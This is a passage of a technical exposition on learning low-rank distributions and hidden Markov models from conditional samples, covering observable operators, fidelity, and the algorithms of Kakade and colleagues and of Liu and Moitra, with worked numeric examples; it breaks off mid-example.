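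Another reason for the gap is that an HMM can only use non-negative numbers. The smallest number of hidden states that can produce a table of probabilities is the table's positive rank. This is the smallest N for which the table is the product of a non-negative matrix with N columns and a non-negative matrix with N rows. *Learning Hidden Markov Models using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2008) notes that computing the positive rank is NP-hard, whereas Gaussian elimination finds the ordinary rank quickly. According to Kakade and colleagues, the positive rank can be exponentially larger than the rank.

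Jaeger's *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series* (2000) describes an extreme case that he calls a probability clock. The clock generates a's and b's, and three numbers describe its state. Each b resets these numbers, and each a rotates them by one radian around a fixed axis and halves them. The probability of another a is 0.55 at the start, falls to 0.31 after two a's, rises to 0.79 after five, and continues to oscillate. An HMM could generate this process only if some polygon with at most one corner per hidden state contained the rotating state and stayed within itself under the rotation. No such polygon exists, because one radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so no finite HMM can reproduce the clock on strings of every length. If the rotation is instead one k-th of a turn, an HMM exists but needs at least k states, although three numbers still suffice.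 For strings of fixed length T, an HMM with 2T states can reproduce either clock by counting the a's since the last b.

*Minimal Realization Problems for Hidden Markov Models* (2014) shows that the rank of the Hankel matrix equals the number of states for all HMMs outside a set of measure zero, so an HMM with randomly chosen parameters almost never has a gap between the two. But noisy parity, which makes HMMs hard to learn from plain samples, belongs to that measure-zero set.

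### A basis of prefixes

A basis for length t is a set of prefixes b of that length whose rows generate all the others. For every prefix h of length t, there are coefficients β_b(h) such that

p(f | h) = Σ β_b(h) · p(f | b) for every continuation f, summed over the basis prefixes b.

If the distribution has rank r, some set of at most r prefixes is a basis.

In the running example, every row lies on the line through the distributions for states A and B. Two different points determine a line, and the four prefixes of length two give four different probabilities of being in A, so any two of them form a basis. With 00 and 11, the weights for 01 come from solving 0.572 = 0.226 · (1 − w) + 0.746 · w, which gives w = 0.666 and

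p(f | 01) = 0.334 · p(f | 00) + 0.666 · p(f | 11).

For the continuation 11, this is 0.421 up to rounding, as in the table. A copier can also find the weights from the table alone.

With 10 and 01 as the basis, the remaining rows lie outside the segment between the two basis rows, so some coefficients are negative:

p(f | 11) = 1.718 · p(f | 01) − 0.718 · p(f | 10).

The coefficients always sum to 1, because every row does.

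A basis alone does not give a compact copy, because there are 2⁵⁰ prefixes of 50 bits and a copier can't store coefficients for each of them.

### One small matrix per symbol

The copier can instead compute the coefficients as a string grows. Suppose it knows β(h) for a prefix h of length t, and the next symbol is o. The probability of o followed by f is p(o | h) · p(f | ho). Applying the basis formula to the continuation of gives

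p(o | h) · p(f | ho) = Σ β_b(h) · p(o | b) · p(f | bo).

Each bo on the right is a prefix of length t + 1, so it has coefficients in the basis for that length. The copier therefore only needs to store coefficients for one-symbol extensions of basis prefixes. It collects them in a matrix A(o, t) with one column for each basis prefix b of length t, equal to p(o | b) · β(bo). The update is then

β(ho) = A(o, t) · β(h) / p(o | h).

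The division turns joint probabilities back into conditional ones. It needs no extra information, because p(o | h) is the sum of the entries of A(o, t) · β(h).

Kakade and colleagues credit this representation to Jaeger. He calls the matrices observable operators because each observed symbol acts as an operator on the state. He obtains them by writing an HMM as one matrix per symbol and allowing negative entries, as long as no string gets a negative probability. *Links Between Multiplicity Automata, Observable Operator Models and Predictive State Representations* (Thon and Jaeger, 2015) brings this model and the closely related weighted automata into one learning framework.

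The following table shows how to compute the probability of 1011 in the running example using the matrices. The bases are {0, 1}, {00, 11} and {000, 111}. The only prefix of length zero is the empty string, which has coefficient 1. The copier skips the division at each step so that the result is the probability of the whole string.

| Symbol read | Matrix, row by row | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0), (0.55) | (0, 0.55) |
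| 0 | (0.613, 0.252), (0, 0.064) | (0.1389, 0.0351) |
| 1 | (0.145, 0), (0.213, 0.722) | (0.0201, 0.0550) |
| 1 | (0.355, 0.730) | 0.0473 |

In the second matrix, the column for prefix 0 is p(0 | 0) = 0.613 times the coefficients of 00, which are (1, 0). The column for prefix 1 is p(0 | 1) = 0.316 times the coefficients of 10, which are (0.798, 0.202). The last matrix has a single row, containing the probabilities of a 1 after 000 and after 111.

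At each step, the entries of the result sum to the probability of the string so far, which is 0.55, then 0.174, 0.0751 and 0.0473. Dividing (0.1389, 0.0351) by 0.174 recovers the coefficients of the prefix 10. To generate text, the copier averages the next-symbol probabilities of the basis prefixes, weighted by the current coefficients, then draws a symbol and updates the coefficients.

The whole representation consists of O · T matrices with at most r² entries each. In the running example, that is at most 800 numbers for strings of 100 symbols. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, strings of 1,000 tokens and rank 100, it could be up to 500 billion.

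The spectral algorithm of Hsu and colleagues corresponds to a simple choice of basis. In a full-rank HMM, the continuation distributions after longer prefixes are linear combinations of those after single symbols, so the algorithm needs only pairs and triples of symbols. Noisy parity needs long basis prefixes. Two prefixes with opposite parities on the secret positions form a basis, and reading any random bit halves both coefficients before renormalisation. If the bit is a 1 at a secret position, the matrix also swaps the coefficients, so a copier can identify the secret positions from the matrices.

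### Finding the basis with exact probabilities

A copier doesn't know in advance which prefixes form a basis, and there are too many to compare them all. With the exact probability oracle and random samples, the algorithm of Kakade and colleagues finds a basis by starting with a guess and using its errors to improve it. They describe the algorithm for an alphabet of two symbols.

For each length t, the learner keeps a set of prefixes and the same number of test continuations. It chooses them so that the square table giving the probability of each continuation after each prefix is invertible. It starts with the all-zero prefix and one test symbol that has nonzero probability after that prefix. Each round has three steps.

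1. The learner computes matrices A(o, t) that give the correct probability for o followed by each test continuation of length t + 1's table, after each chosen prefix of length t. This is a system of linear equations, and the invertible table ensures that it has a solution.
2. It draws random strings from the model. For the opening part of each length, it multiplies the matrices to predict the probability of that part followed by each test continuation, and compares the prediction with the oracle's answer.
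3. If a prediction is wrong, the learner goes back along the string to a length τ at which all predictions are right but some prediction for length τ + 1 is wrong. It adds the first τ symbols to the chosen prefixes. The new test continuation is the next symbol of the string followed by the test continuation that failed.

When every prediction in a round is right, the learner stops and keeps the matrices.

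In the running example, the learner starts with 0 as the only prefix of length one and 0 as the only test continuation. A 0 has probability 0.613 after 0 and 0.316 after 1, so the learner treats the row for 1 as 0.516 times the row for 0. This makes its prediction for 10 correct, but it predicts 0.044 for 110 when the true probability is 0.105. The learner therefore adds 1 to the prefixes of length one and 10 to their test continuations.

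| Prefix | Continuation 0 | Continuation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.190 |

The rows are now linearly independent. For strings of four symbols, the learner needs one such correction at each of lengths one, two and three, and its copy is then exact.

Every failure raises the rank of a table by one. At length τ, some combination of the chosen rows matches the new prefix on all the old test continuations but gives the wrong value on the new one. If the new column were a combination of the old columns, a match on the old columns would force a match on the new one too, so the new column is independent of the old ones. No table can have rank above r, and there are T lengths, so there are at most rT failures.

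On noisy parity, the first wrong predictions involve the label. The algorithm then forms each new test continuation by adding one symbol to the front of an earlier one, so the tests grow backwards from the label until they cover the secret positions. It therefore finds long tests without searching through all of them.

The method is close to the algorithm of Beimel and colleagues for weighted automata, but it replaces equivalence queries with random strings, as Angluin's variant of L* does. These strings come from the model being copied, so the tests weight errors the same way total variation distance does.

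### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 of Kakade and colleagues covers every distribution of rank r over binary strings of length T. Given the exact probability oracle and random samples, their algorithm runs in time polynomial in r, T, 1/ε and log(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a compact representation of a distribution within total variation distance ε of the original. The theorem requires no conditions on determinants or singular values, so it covers noisy parity and every other HMM that is hard to learn from plain samples.

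The learner may stop while its matrices are still wrong on some strings, and their products may not form a probability distribution. So it converts the predictions into next-symbol probabilities, limiting one symbol's probability to the range from 0 to 1 and giving the remainder to the other symbol. The resulting distribution gives the correct probability to every string that passes the checks at all lengths, so its total variation distance from the original is at most the probability that a random string fails a check.

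The argument used for the random tests in L* also gives the number of random strings needed here. There are at most rT + 1 rounds, so ln((rT + 1)/δ)/ε strings per round are enough. For rank r = 2, T = 100 symbols and ε = δ = 0.01, this is 991 strings per round and about 200,000 in total. The bound that Kakade and colleagues state, of order rT⁵ · log(rT/δ)/ε², gives about 2 × 10¹⁵, ignoring constant factors. The theorem requires only a polynomial bound, and both are polynomial.

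### What goes wrong with estimated probabilities

The algorithm depends on exact equality, but a learner with the conditional sampling oracle can only estimate probabilities. Estimation errors would make almost every string count as a failure, so the learner would keep adding prefixes. The learner therefore has to tolerate small errors and know how much they can affect the copy.

The exact oracle can immediately reveal extremely small differences in probability. Halfway through a noisy parity string with 100 random bits and 20 per cent noise, one continuation has probability 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶, depending on the parity so far. Detecting this difference by counting how often the continuation appears would take on the order of 10¹⁵ draws. The learner needs fewer draws if it estimates one symbol's probability at a time and multiplies the estimates. But Kakade and colleagues point out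 that the system of linear equations for the matrices can have exponentially small singular values, so small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the solution.

A poor choice of basis makes this worse. In the running example, 00 and 10 form a basis, but their rows are similar, and

p(f | 11) = 4.95 · p(f | 10) − 3.95 · p(f | 00).

An error of 0.01 in each basis row can thus become an error of 0.089 in the row for 11. If errors grew ninefold at every step, an initial error of one in a billion would exceed 1 after ten steps. A basis with small coefficients reduces the growth at each step, but errors can still compound through repeated multiplication.

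The errors in the strings' probabilities must also be small when added together. There are about 10³⁰ binary strings of length 100, so errors of 10⁻²⁰ on each could add up to 10¹⁰. Hsu and colleagues control this sum by relating their matrices to the HMM's hidden states. In those coordinates, the entries of the state vector are joint probabilities of the string so far and a hidden state, so they sum to 1 over all strings and states. An error made at one step therefore doesn't grow when summed over all the strings that lead up to it. A general low-rank distribution has no hidden states to limit the errors this way, and its coefficients can be large with opposite signs even when their sum is a small probability.

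The estimated matrices may not define a distribution. Jaeger illustrates his learning method by estimating two matrices from a string of 20 symbols. Multiplying them out for the string ababab gives a probability of about −0.0005. He gives conditions for a valid set of matrices, but they don't provide a way to check whether a given set is valid.

The learner can make its estimates consistent by estimating the next-symbol distribution after each prefix once and reusing that estimate whenever the prefix appears again. Liu and Moitra show that its answers are then the exact probabilities of some distribution close to the original. But the estimation errors after different prefixes are unrelated, so this nearby distribution need not have low rank even though the original does, and Theorem 1 therefore doesn't apply to it.

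## Fidelity and the first algorithm for learning from sampled continuations

Theorem 2 of Kakade and colleagues replaces the exact probability oracle with the conditional sampling oracle. The learner keeps the same representation, a basis of prefixes and small matrices, but has to estimate the matrices from random continuations. It therefore has to overcome linear equations that magnify small errors, and errors that compound over T matrix multiplications.

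### Shrinking the linear system

To build the matrices, the learner needs the coefficients β_b(x) of every prefix x that extends a basis prefix by one symbol. The basis formula, p(f | x) = Σ β_b(x) · p(f | b), gives one equation for each continuation f.

Halfway through a noisy parity string with 100 random bits, the linear system has 2⁵¹ equations in two unknowns. With 20 per cent noise and one basis prefix of each parity, its singular values are about 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, so solving it can magnify an error more than 50 million times.

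Kakade and colleagues use a preconditioner, a reweighting that makes a linear system less sensitive to errors. Let d(f) be the average of p(f | b) over the basis prefixes. Choose a basis prefix b′, multiply each equation by p(f | b′)/d(f), and add up the results over all continuations. This gives

q(b′, x) = Σ G(b′, b) · β_b(x), summed over b, where

G(b′, b) = Σ p(f | b′) · p(f | b) / d(f), summed over f,

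and q(b′, x) is the same sum with x in place of b. There is one such equation for each b′, so the new system has only as many equations as there are basis prefixes.

In the running example, with strings of four symbols and the basis {00, 11}, the equations for the prefix 01 are

1.148 · β₀₀ + 0.852 · β₁₁ = 0.951

0.852 · β₀₀ + 1.148 · β₁₁ = 1.049.

The solution is 0.334 and 0.666, the same coefficients that the full table of continuations gave.

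How much this system magnifies errors depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of G, which is 0.30 here. If each right-hand side is off by 0.01, the difference between the two coefficients can be off by 0.02/0.30, or about 0.07. With the basis {00, 10}, whose rows are similar, the eigenvalue is 0.0136 and the same errors can shift the difference by about 1.5, so preconditioning does not make up for a poor choice of basis.

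Dividing by d(f) removes the problem caused by long continuations. In noisy parity, d(f) is 2⁻⁵¹ for every continuation at the halfway point, and the division cancels the tiny factors in the numerator. The eigenvalues of G are 2 and 0.72, however long the string is.

### Estimating the entries from samples

The entry G(b′, b) is the average of p(f | b′)/d(f) over random continuations f of the prefix b. To estimate it, the learner draws continuations of b from the oracle. For each continuation f and each basis prefix, it uses repeated draws to estimate the probability of each successive token of f, then multiplies these estimates to get the probability of f after that prefix. It averages the results over the n basis prefixes to get d(f), then averages the ratios p(f | b′)/d(f) over the sampled continuations. Each ratio is at most n because p(f | b′) is one of the n nonnegative numbers whose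 average is d(f), so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the number of continuations the learner needs.

In the noisy parity example, every next-token probability along a continuation is one half until the label. The ratio is 1.6 if the label is the more likely one after b′, and 0.4 otherwise. The average is 1.36 if b and b′ have the same parity and 0.64 if they have opposite parities. If the ratios were exact, about 1,500 continuations would be enough to estimate this average to within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence.

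To avoid estimating the probabilities of rare tokens accurately, the learner sets its estimate of p(f | b) to zero if any token along f appears to have probability below a threshold. This is safe because the coefficients are bounded. Suppose the squares of the coefficients of x sum to at most 1, so that their absolute values sum to at most √n. No basis prefix gives f a probability above n · d(f), so p(f | x) is at most n^(3/2) · d(f). The terms that the learner drops from the sum for b and x therefore add up to at most n^(3/2) times the total probability of the dropped continuations after b. Dropping them also lowers some of the averages d(f), which raises the factor in this bound from n^(3/2) to the order of n^(5/2). Lowering the threshold can make the bound arbitrarily small.

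If a basis contains more prefixes than the rank requires, some eigenvalues of G are zero. Sampling errors turn these zeros into small nonzero numbers, and solving the equations directly would divide by them. The learner therefore discards every eigenvector whose estimated eigenvalue is below a cutoff and penalizes large coefficients when it solves the system.

### Keeping errors from multiplying

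The copy's probability for a string is a product of estimated matrices. The total variation distance adds up the errors in these products over all Oᵀ strings. A standard way to bound the error in a product is to replace the true matrices with the estimated ones one at a time, and to bound the effect of each replacement using the norms of the other matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

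This bound is far too loose. In the running example, with bases consisting of an all-zero and an all-one prefix, the matrices for 0 and 1 have norms of about 0.67 and 0.76. These norms sum to 1.43, so the bound allows the total error to grow by 43 per cent at every step, or more than 10¹⁵-fold over 100 steps. Hsu and colleagues avoided this growth by relating their matrices to hidden states, which a general low-rank distribution doesn't have.

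Kakade and colleagues instead write the error as a combination of the coefficient vectors of actual prefixes. Suppose that after some string, the copy's vector in the basis {00, 11} is off by (0.01, −0.01). This is the same as adding 0.01 times the coefficients of 00 and subtracting 0.01 times those of 11. If the remaining matrices are correct, they extend these two prefixes just as they would extend any others. The probability of the string followed by f is then off by

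0.01 · p(f | 00) − 0.01 · p(f | 11).

The absolute values of these errors sum to at most 0.02 over all continuations, however long the continuations are. In general, the correct matrix for symbol o turns β(h) into p(o | h) · β(ho). The probabilities p(o | h) sum to 1 over the symbols, so existing errors spread over more strings without growing in total.

The matrices are slightly wrong, so each step also adds new error. Suppose every matrix is accurate to within η. After a string x, the correct vector is p(x) · β(x), and the next matrix adds an error of at most about η · p(x) for each of the O possible symbols. The probabilities p(x) sum to 1 over all strings of the same length, so one step adds about Oη. It also multiplies the errors from earlier steps by a factor of only about 1 + Oη. Kakade and colleagues prove that for strings of length T, the total variation distance is at most 2OTη,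 as long as η is below 1/(12OT). The error therefore grows linearly with the length of the string instead of exponentially. For binary strings of length 100 and a target distance of 0.1, the bound requires each matrix to be accurate to within 0.00025.

The proof also requires the squares of each prefix's coefficients to sum to at most 1. The learner can ensure this by repeating each basis prefix k times, because its coefficient can then be split equally among the copies, which divides the sum of squares by k. With the basis {00, 10}, the prefix 11 has coefficients −3.95 and 4.95, so 41 copies of each basis prefix are enough.

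No similar trick makes η small. The matrices must be accurate in every direction that the continuation distributions span, and the learner can achieve this only if the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of G is large enough.

### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the condition that guarantees a suitable basis. A distribution has fidelity Δ if, for every prefix length, there is a basis of at most 1/Δ prefixes such that

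σ₊(W^½ · M · D⁻¹ · Mᵀ · W^½) ≥ Δ.

M is the matrix of continuation probabilities, with a row for each prefix h of that length and a column for each continuation f. D is a diagonal matrix that contains the averages d(f) over the basis, so D⁻¹ applies the preconditioner's weights. W is a diagonal matrix that contains the probabilities p(h) of the prefixes. The entry for two prefixes h and h′ is therefore

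√(p(h) · p(h′)) · Σ p(f | h) · p(f | h′) / d(f), summed over f.

Finally, σ₊ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the matrix. The matrix usually has many zero eigenvalues because the number of prefixes is much larger than the rank, but these zeros are harmless. A small nonzero eigenvalue means the continuation distributions differ in some direction that is hard to detect, either because the difference is slight or because it appears only for rare prefixes.

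For prefixes of length two in the running example, the basis {00, 11} gives nonzero eigenvalues of about 1 and 0.11. The larger one comes mainly from the average continuation distribution, which all prefixes share, and the smaller one from the differences between prefixes.

### Why random prefixes form a basis

The definition only requires that a good basis exists. To find one, the learner draws random prefixes of each length from the model. W weights each prefix by its probability, so the matrix in the definition has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a certain average over random prefixes. The average over a large enough sample is close to the true average. If the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the true average is at least Δ, that of the sample average is very likely at least Δ/2, so the sample covers every direction. Kakade and colleagues show that about 1/Δ⁸ prefixes of each length are enough,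 up to a logarithmic factor, and that the resulting G has large enough eigenvalues.

In noisy parity, any two prefixes of opposite parity form a basis. If 20 random prefixes each cover at least one secret position, the chance that they all have the same parity is about one in 500,000. A learner with plain samples could also collect these prefixes, but could not request more continuations of them. The oracle helps this algorithm by letting it sample repeatedly from ordinary prefixes, not by letting it reach unusual ones.

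### Theorem 2 and the models it covers

Theorem 2 applies to every distribution of rank r and fidelity Δ over strings of length T. With the conditional sampling oracle, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in r, T, O, 1/Δ, 1/ε and log(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns matrices that define an approximation within total variation distance ε of the original distribution. Some of the approximate probabilities may be slightly negative, but the bound on the summed error still holds.

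The number of queries in the proof is of order

r³ · O⁹ · T¹¹ / (ε⁶ · Δ¹¹⁹),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Much of the last exponent comes from the size of the basis, which grows as 1/Δ⁸ and enters the count to the 21st power. For noisy parity with 100 random bits, 20 per cent noise and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 3 × 10⁸⁴ queries, while the method that tests one position at a time needs 5,200. Nobody could run the algorithm with these guarantees.

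Noisy parity nevertheless has high fidelity. With noise rate α, the smaller eigenvalue is (1 − 2α)², or 0.36 at 20 per cent noise. Kakade and colleagues prove a bound half as large, which is enough for the theorem. Their general method can therefore learn noisy parity, the standard example of an HMM that is hard to learn from plain samples.

The HMMs that earlier algorithms could learn from plain samples also have high fidelity. For full-rank HMMs, the fidelity is at least the square of the smallest singular value of the table of symbol pairs, which guarantees a fidelity of at least 0.021 in the running example. Hsu and colleagues' algorithm also depends on this singular value. In 2017, Sharan and co-authors studied another class of HMMs, with S hidden states and fewer than S symbols. They required that short stretches of text before and after a given moment, each about log S symbols long,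 reliably distinguish the hidden states, and that no state be too rare. The fidelity of these HMMs is at least one over a polynomial in S.

### Models with low fidelity

Kakade and colleagues note that some HMMs have exponentially small fidelity. For example, a model could output 50 random bits, then 50 ones if those bits match a secret password, or 50 more random bits if they don't. An HMM with about 100 hidden states can do this by tracking how much of the password has appeared.

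The matrix for prefixes of length 50 has only two different rows, but every basis must include the password, because no combination of other prefixes produces its row. In a basis of n prefixes, the average probability of 50 ones is then at least 1/n. The password has probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so the smaller nonzero eigenvalue is at most n · 2⁻⁵⁰. Since n can be at most 1/Δ, the fidelity is at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The formula then gives more than 10⁸⁹⁵ queries. Random prefixes also fail as a basis here, since a million of them would have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of including the password.

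Yet this model is trivial to copy, because the password almost never appears and 100 fair coin flips are within total variation distance 2⁻⁵⁰ of the model. Noisy parity behaves similarly when the noise rate is close to 50 per cent. At 49.9 per cent, its fidelity is about 0.000004, although fair coin flips are within distance 0.001 of it. At exactly 50 per cent, the small eigenvalue becomes zero and no longer counts, so the fidelity jumps to 1. Low fidelity can thus mean that the model is very close to a simpler one.

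Finding a basis is not the main obstacle either, because Kakade and colleagues give another algorithm that finds an approximate one without assuming high fidelity. It does require every possible next symbol to have some minimum probability. The learner draws random prefixes and checks whether their continuation distributions can be approximated by linear combinations, with bounded coefficients, of those in its current basis. If a prefix fails this check, the learner adds it to the basis. In a space of r dimensions, this can happen only a limited number of times, and the final basis has on the order of r²T³ prefixes, up to logarithmic factors. The basis represents continuation distributions well on average over random prefixes, so it can miss rare prefixes such as the password.

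The proof uses high fidelity only to control errors, because it needs the matrices to be accurate even in directions with tiny eigenvalues. A natural remedy is to ignore those directions. Doing so in the password example leaves fair coin flips, but Kakade and colleagues did not know whether it would preserve low rank in general. They compare the problem to approximating an HMM by one with fewer states. They had no evidence that low-fidelity models are hard to learn from conditional samples. They left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for every low-rank distribution, and Liu and Moitra later proved that one does.

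## Barycentric spanners and the algorithm that copies any low-rank model

Liu and Moitra proved that a copier can learn any low-rank distribution from conditional samples, regardless of the distribution's fidelity. Their algorithm takes a rank r, an error tolerance ε, and access to the conditional sampling oracle for an unknown distribution of rank r over strings of T symbols. It runs in time polynomial in r, T, O and 1/ε. With probability at least 1 − ε, it outputs a description of a distribution within total variation distance ε of the original. A second algorithm generates strings from this description without further queries. The proof dates from November 2024, and the final version appeared in June 2025 in the proceedings of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing.

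Like the algorithm of Kakade and colleagues, this one describes a prefix by its coefficients in a small basis of prefixes. The two differ in how they choose the basis and how they get from one length's basis to the next.

### A basis with small coefficients

A barycentric spanner of a collection of vectors is a subset such that every vector in the collection is a linear combination of the subset's vectors with coefficients between −1 and 1. Awerbuch and Kleinberg introduced the idea in work on online routing. *Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm* (2018) uses it, as Liu and Moitra do, to limit the effect of sampling noise. If the errors in each of r basis rows sum to at most 0.01, the errors in any combination with such coefficients sum to at most 0.01r.

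Every finite collection of vectors has a barycentric spanner, and *Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm* gives a short proof. Suppose the vectors span r dimensions. Any r of them form the columns of a square matrix, and we pick v₁, …, v_r to maximize the absolute value of its determinant. Any other vector in the collection is a combination v = c₁v₁ + … + c_r·v_r. Replacing the column v_j with v multiplies the determinant by c_j. This can't increase the determinant's absolute value, so c_j must lie between −1 and 1.

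In the running example, the row of a prefix of length two depends only on the probability a that the next hidden state is A, so we can write it as (a, 1 − a). The determinant for two prefixes is then the difference between their values of a. The table gives the absolute value of this determinant for each possible basis, along with the largest coefficient needed to express all four prefixes in that basis.

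| Basis | Determinant | Largest coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 11 | 0.520 | 1.00 |
| 10, 11 | 0.415 | 1.25 |
| 00, 01 | 0.346 | 1.50 |
| 10, 01 | 0.241 | 1.72 |
| 01, 11 | 0.173 | 3.00 |
| 00, 10 | 0.105 | 4.95 |

Only 00 and 11 form a barycentric spanner. They express the other two prefixes as ordinary averages, with coefficients between 0 and 1.

Finding the largest determinant exactly could take a long time, so Liu and Moitra allow coefficients of up to 2. Their procedure starts with any independent set of r vectors. Whenever another vector needs a coefficient above 2 on some basis vector, the procedure replaces that basis vector with it. Each swap more than doubles the determinant, so there can't be many. Starting from 00 and 10, the procedure replaces 10 with 11 and reaches the best basis in one swap. Starting from 10 and 01, it stops immediately, because the largest coefficient,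 1.72, is below 2.

*Volumetric Spanners* (2013) describes a version for infinite collections. It makes on the order of r² · log r calls to a procedure that finds the vector that maximizes any given linear function. A copier has no such procedure for the 2⁵⁰ prefixes of 50 bits, and can't compute their rows exactly either. Most of Liu and Moitra's learning algorithm deals with these two problems.

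### Probabilities from a partly built tree

The learner first uses its samples to estimate the next-symbol distribution after each prefix. It does this only once per prefix so that its probability estimates are consistent. Liu and Moitra picture these estimates as labels on a tree with a node for every prefix and an edge from each prefix to each of its one-symbol extensions. The probability of a string is the product of the labels on the path from the root.

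Suppose in the running example the learner estimates the chance of a 1 as 0.56 at the start, 0.67 after 1 and 0.73 after 11. The tree then gives 111 a probability of 0.274 and 110 a probability of 0.101. These add up to 0.375, the tree's probability for 11. If the learner had drawn new samples to estimate each of these three probabilities, the first two would probably not have added up to the third.

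The full tree has Oᵀ leaves, so the learner labels each node only when its label is needed. The samples at different nodes are independent, so the answers have the same distribution as if the learner had labelled the whole tree in advance. Answering N questions requires labelling at most NT nodes.

If every next-symbol distribution in the tree is within total variation distance ε/T of the true one, the distribution of the whole continuation after any prefix is within ε. For 100 binary symbols and ε = 0.01, each label must be accurate to within 0.0001, which takes about 265 million draws per node for 99 per cent confidence. The learner also raises any label below ε/(100·O²) to that value, because later steps take logarithms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, this minimum is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

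From here on the learner copies the distribution defined by the tree, which is close to the original. But the labels contain unrelated errors, so the tree's rows lie only approximately in an r-dimensional space, and the remaining steps have to work despite this.

### Short vectors in place of exponentially long rows

A row has an entry for every possible continuation, so the learner works with a random selection of entries. Given k prefixes, let D be the average of their continuation distributions. To draw a continuation from D, the learner picks one of the k prefixes at random and continues it. It draws m continuations f₁, …, f_m in this way and replaces the row of each prefix h with the vector

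v_h = ( p(f₁ | h) / (m · D(f₁)), …, p(f_m | h) / (m · D(f_m)) ).

Dividing by D compensates for some continuations being drawn more often than others. For any linear combination of these short vectors, the sum of the absolute values of its entries is on average the same as for the full rows. With enough draws, the sum is close to that average for all combinations with bounded coefficients. If such a combination nearly vanishes for the short vectors, it therefore nearly vanishes for the full rows, so a spanner of the short vectors is an approximate spanner of the rows.

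In the running example with strings of four symbols, the absolute differences between the rows for 00 and 11 sum to 0.728. Suppose ten draws from the average of the two rows give 11 four times, 10 twice, 01 once and 00 three times. The absolute differences between the two short vectors then sum to 0.734. Sampling saves nothing here, because the short vectors have ten entries and the full rows have only four. But the number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of continuations.

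The choice of D is essential. The earlier password model writes 50 random bits, then 50 ones if those bits match the password and 50 more random bits otherwise. The password's row gives 50 ones a probability of 1, while every other row is uniform over 2⁵⁰ continuations, so the absolute differences between the password's row and any other row sum to almost 2. If the learner drew continuations uniformly, it would almost certainly never see 50 ones and would estimate the sum as 1. If it draws half its continuations from each of the two rows, about half of them are 50 ones and the estimate is almost exactly 2.

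Every ratio p(f | h)/D(f) is at most k, as in Kakade and colleagues' estimates, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the number of draws needed for one combination. Liu and Moitra cover all combinations by applying the inequality to a fine grid of coefficients. The number of draws depends on the grid's size only through its logarithm.

### A spanner that covers most prefixes

There are also too many prefixes to examine, so the learner draws random ones from the tree's distribution. The sample may not contain a basis for the rows of all prefixes, because some rows may belong only to prefixes that almost never appear. But if the sample is large enough, its barycentric spanner very likely expresses the rows of most prefixes with coefficients between −1 and 1.

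We can check this for rank 2, ignoring errors in the rows. Suppose that a given pair in a sample of n prefixes misses more than 1 per cent of all prefixes, weighted by probability. The chance that it still covers the other n − 2 prefixes in the sample is at most 0.99ⁿ⁻². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so with n = 1,900 the chance that any such pair covers the whole sample is below 1 per cent. The sample's spanner does cover the whole sample, so with 99 per cent confidence it misses at most 1 per cent of all prefixes. Liu and Moitra use a cruder bound, which requires (r/ε)¹⁰ · log(1/δ) samples to miss at most a fraction ε of prefixes with probability 1 − δ. For r = 2 and ε = 0.01, (r/ε)¹⁰ alone is about 10²³.

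Allowing the spanner to miss rare prefixes removes the need for high fidelity. In the password model, 1,900 random prefixes almost certainly don't include the password, so their rows are all the same and the spanner has only one prefix. Apart from estimation errors, the copy built from it generates fair coin flips, whose distribution is very close to the original's. Kakade and colleagues' proof needed a basis that included the password, but Liu and Moitra's only needs combinations that come close to most rows. If two basis rows are nearly the same, many different coefficients give nearly the same combination, and the algorithm can use any of them.

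The swapping procedure could treat errors in the tree as extra dimensions, so the learner first applies a singular value decomposition to the short vectors and discards the directions whose singular values are no larger than the noise. This leaves at most r dimensions, so the spanner has at most r prefixes. The method works only if the errors in the tree are much smaller than the error allowed in the spanner.

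The learner builds the spanners in order of length. Its candidates for length t + 1 are random prefixes of that length and all one-symbol extensions of the spanner prefixes of length t. The new spanner expresses every candidate approximately, with coefficients of up to 2. Most other prefixes need coefficients of up to 2r, because they are combinations of r sampled prefixes, each of which is a combination of spanner prefixes.

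For each length, the learner stores the spanner prefixes and their next-symbol probabilities. It also stores short vectors for these prefixes and for the one-symbol extensions of the previous length's spanner. Liu and Moitra's learner leaves the coefficients of each extension to be computed during generation, whereas Kakade and colleagues' learner computes them during learning and saves them as matrices.

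### How repeated changes of basis multiply errors

As before, the copier draws each symbol o from the average of the basis prefixes' next-symbol probabilities, weighted by the current coefficients. If the string so far is x, with coefficients c_h, the continuation probabilities after xo are sums over the spanner prefixes h:

p(f | xo) ≈ Σ c_h · (p(o | h) / p(o | x)) · p(f | ho).

The right-hand side is a combination of the extensions ho, and the copier now has to rewrite it in terms of the next spanner.

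The obvious method is to replace each extension with its own combination of spanner prefixes. Each combination has up to r coefficients of size up to 2, so the total size of the coefficients can grow by a factor of 2r at each symbol. For r = 2 and 100 symbols, the growth could be as large as 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The correct coefficients can't grow like this, since bounded ones exist for most prefixes, but errors are multiplied in the same way and nothing keeps them small.

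The copier could try to limit the damage by replacing its estimate at each step with the nearest combination that has bounded coefficients. Let K be the set of distributions that such combinations can produce. For most strings, the true distribution P of the continuation is in K, apart from a small error, but the copier only has an estimate W, which may lie outside K. If it replaces W with Q, the point of K closest to W in total variation distance, then Q is at least as close to W as P is. By the triangle inequality, the distance from Q to P is at most twice the distance from W to P.

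Moitra notes in his lecture that this factor of two is tight, and a small example shows why. Suppose there are four possible continuations and W gives each of them probability 0.25. Let K consist of all mixtures of

P = (0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.25) and P′ = (0.25, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15).

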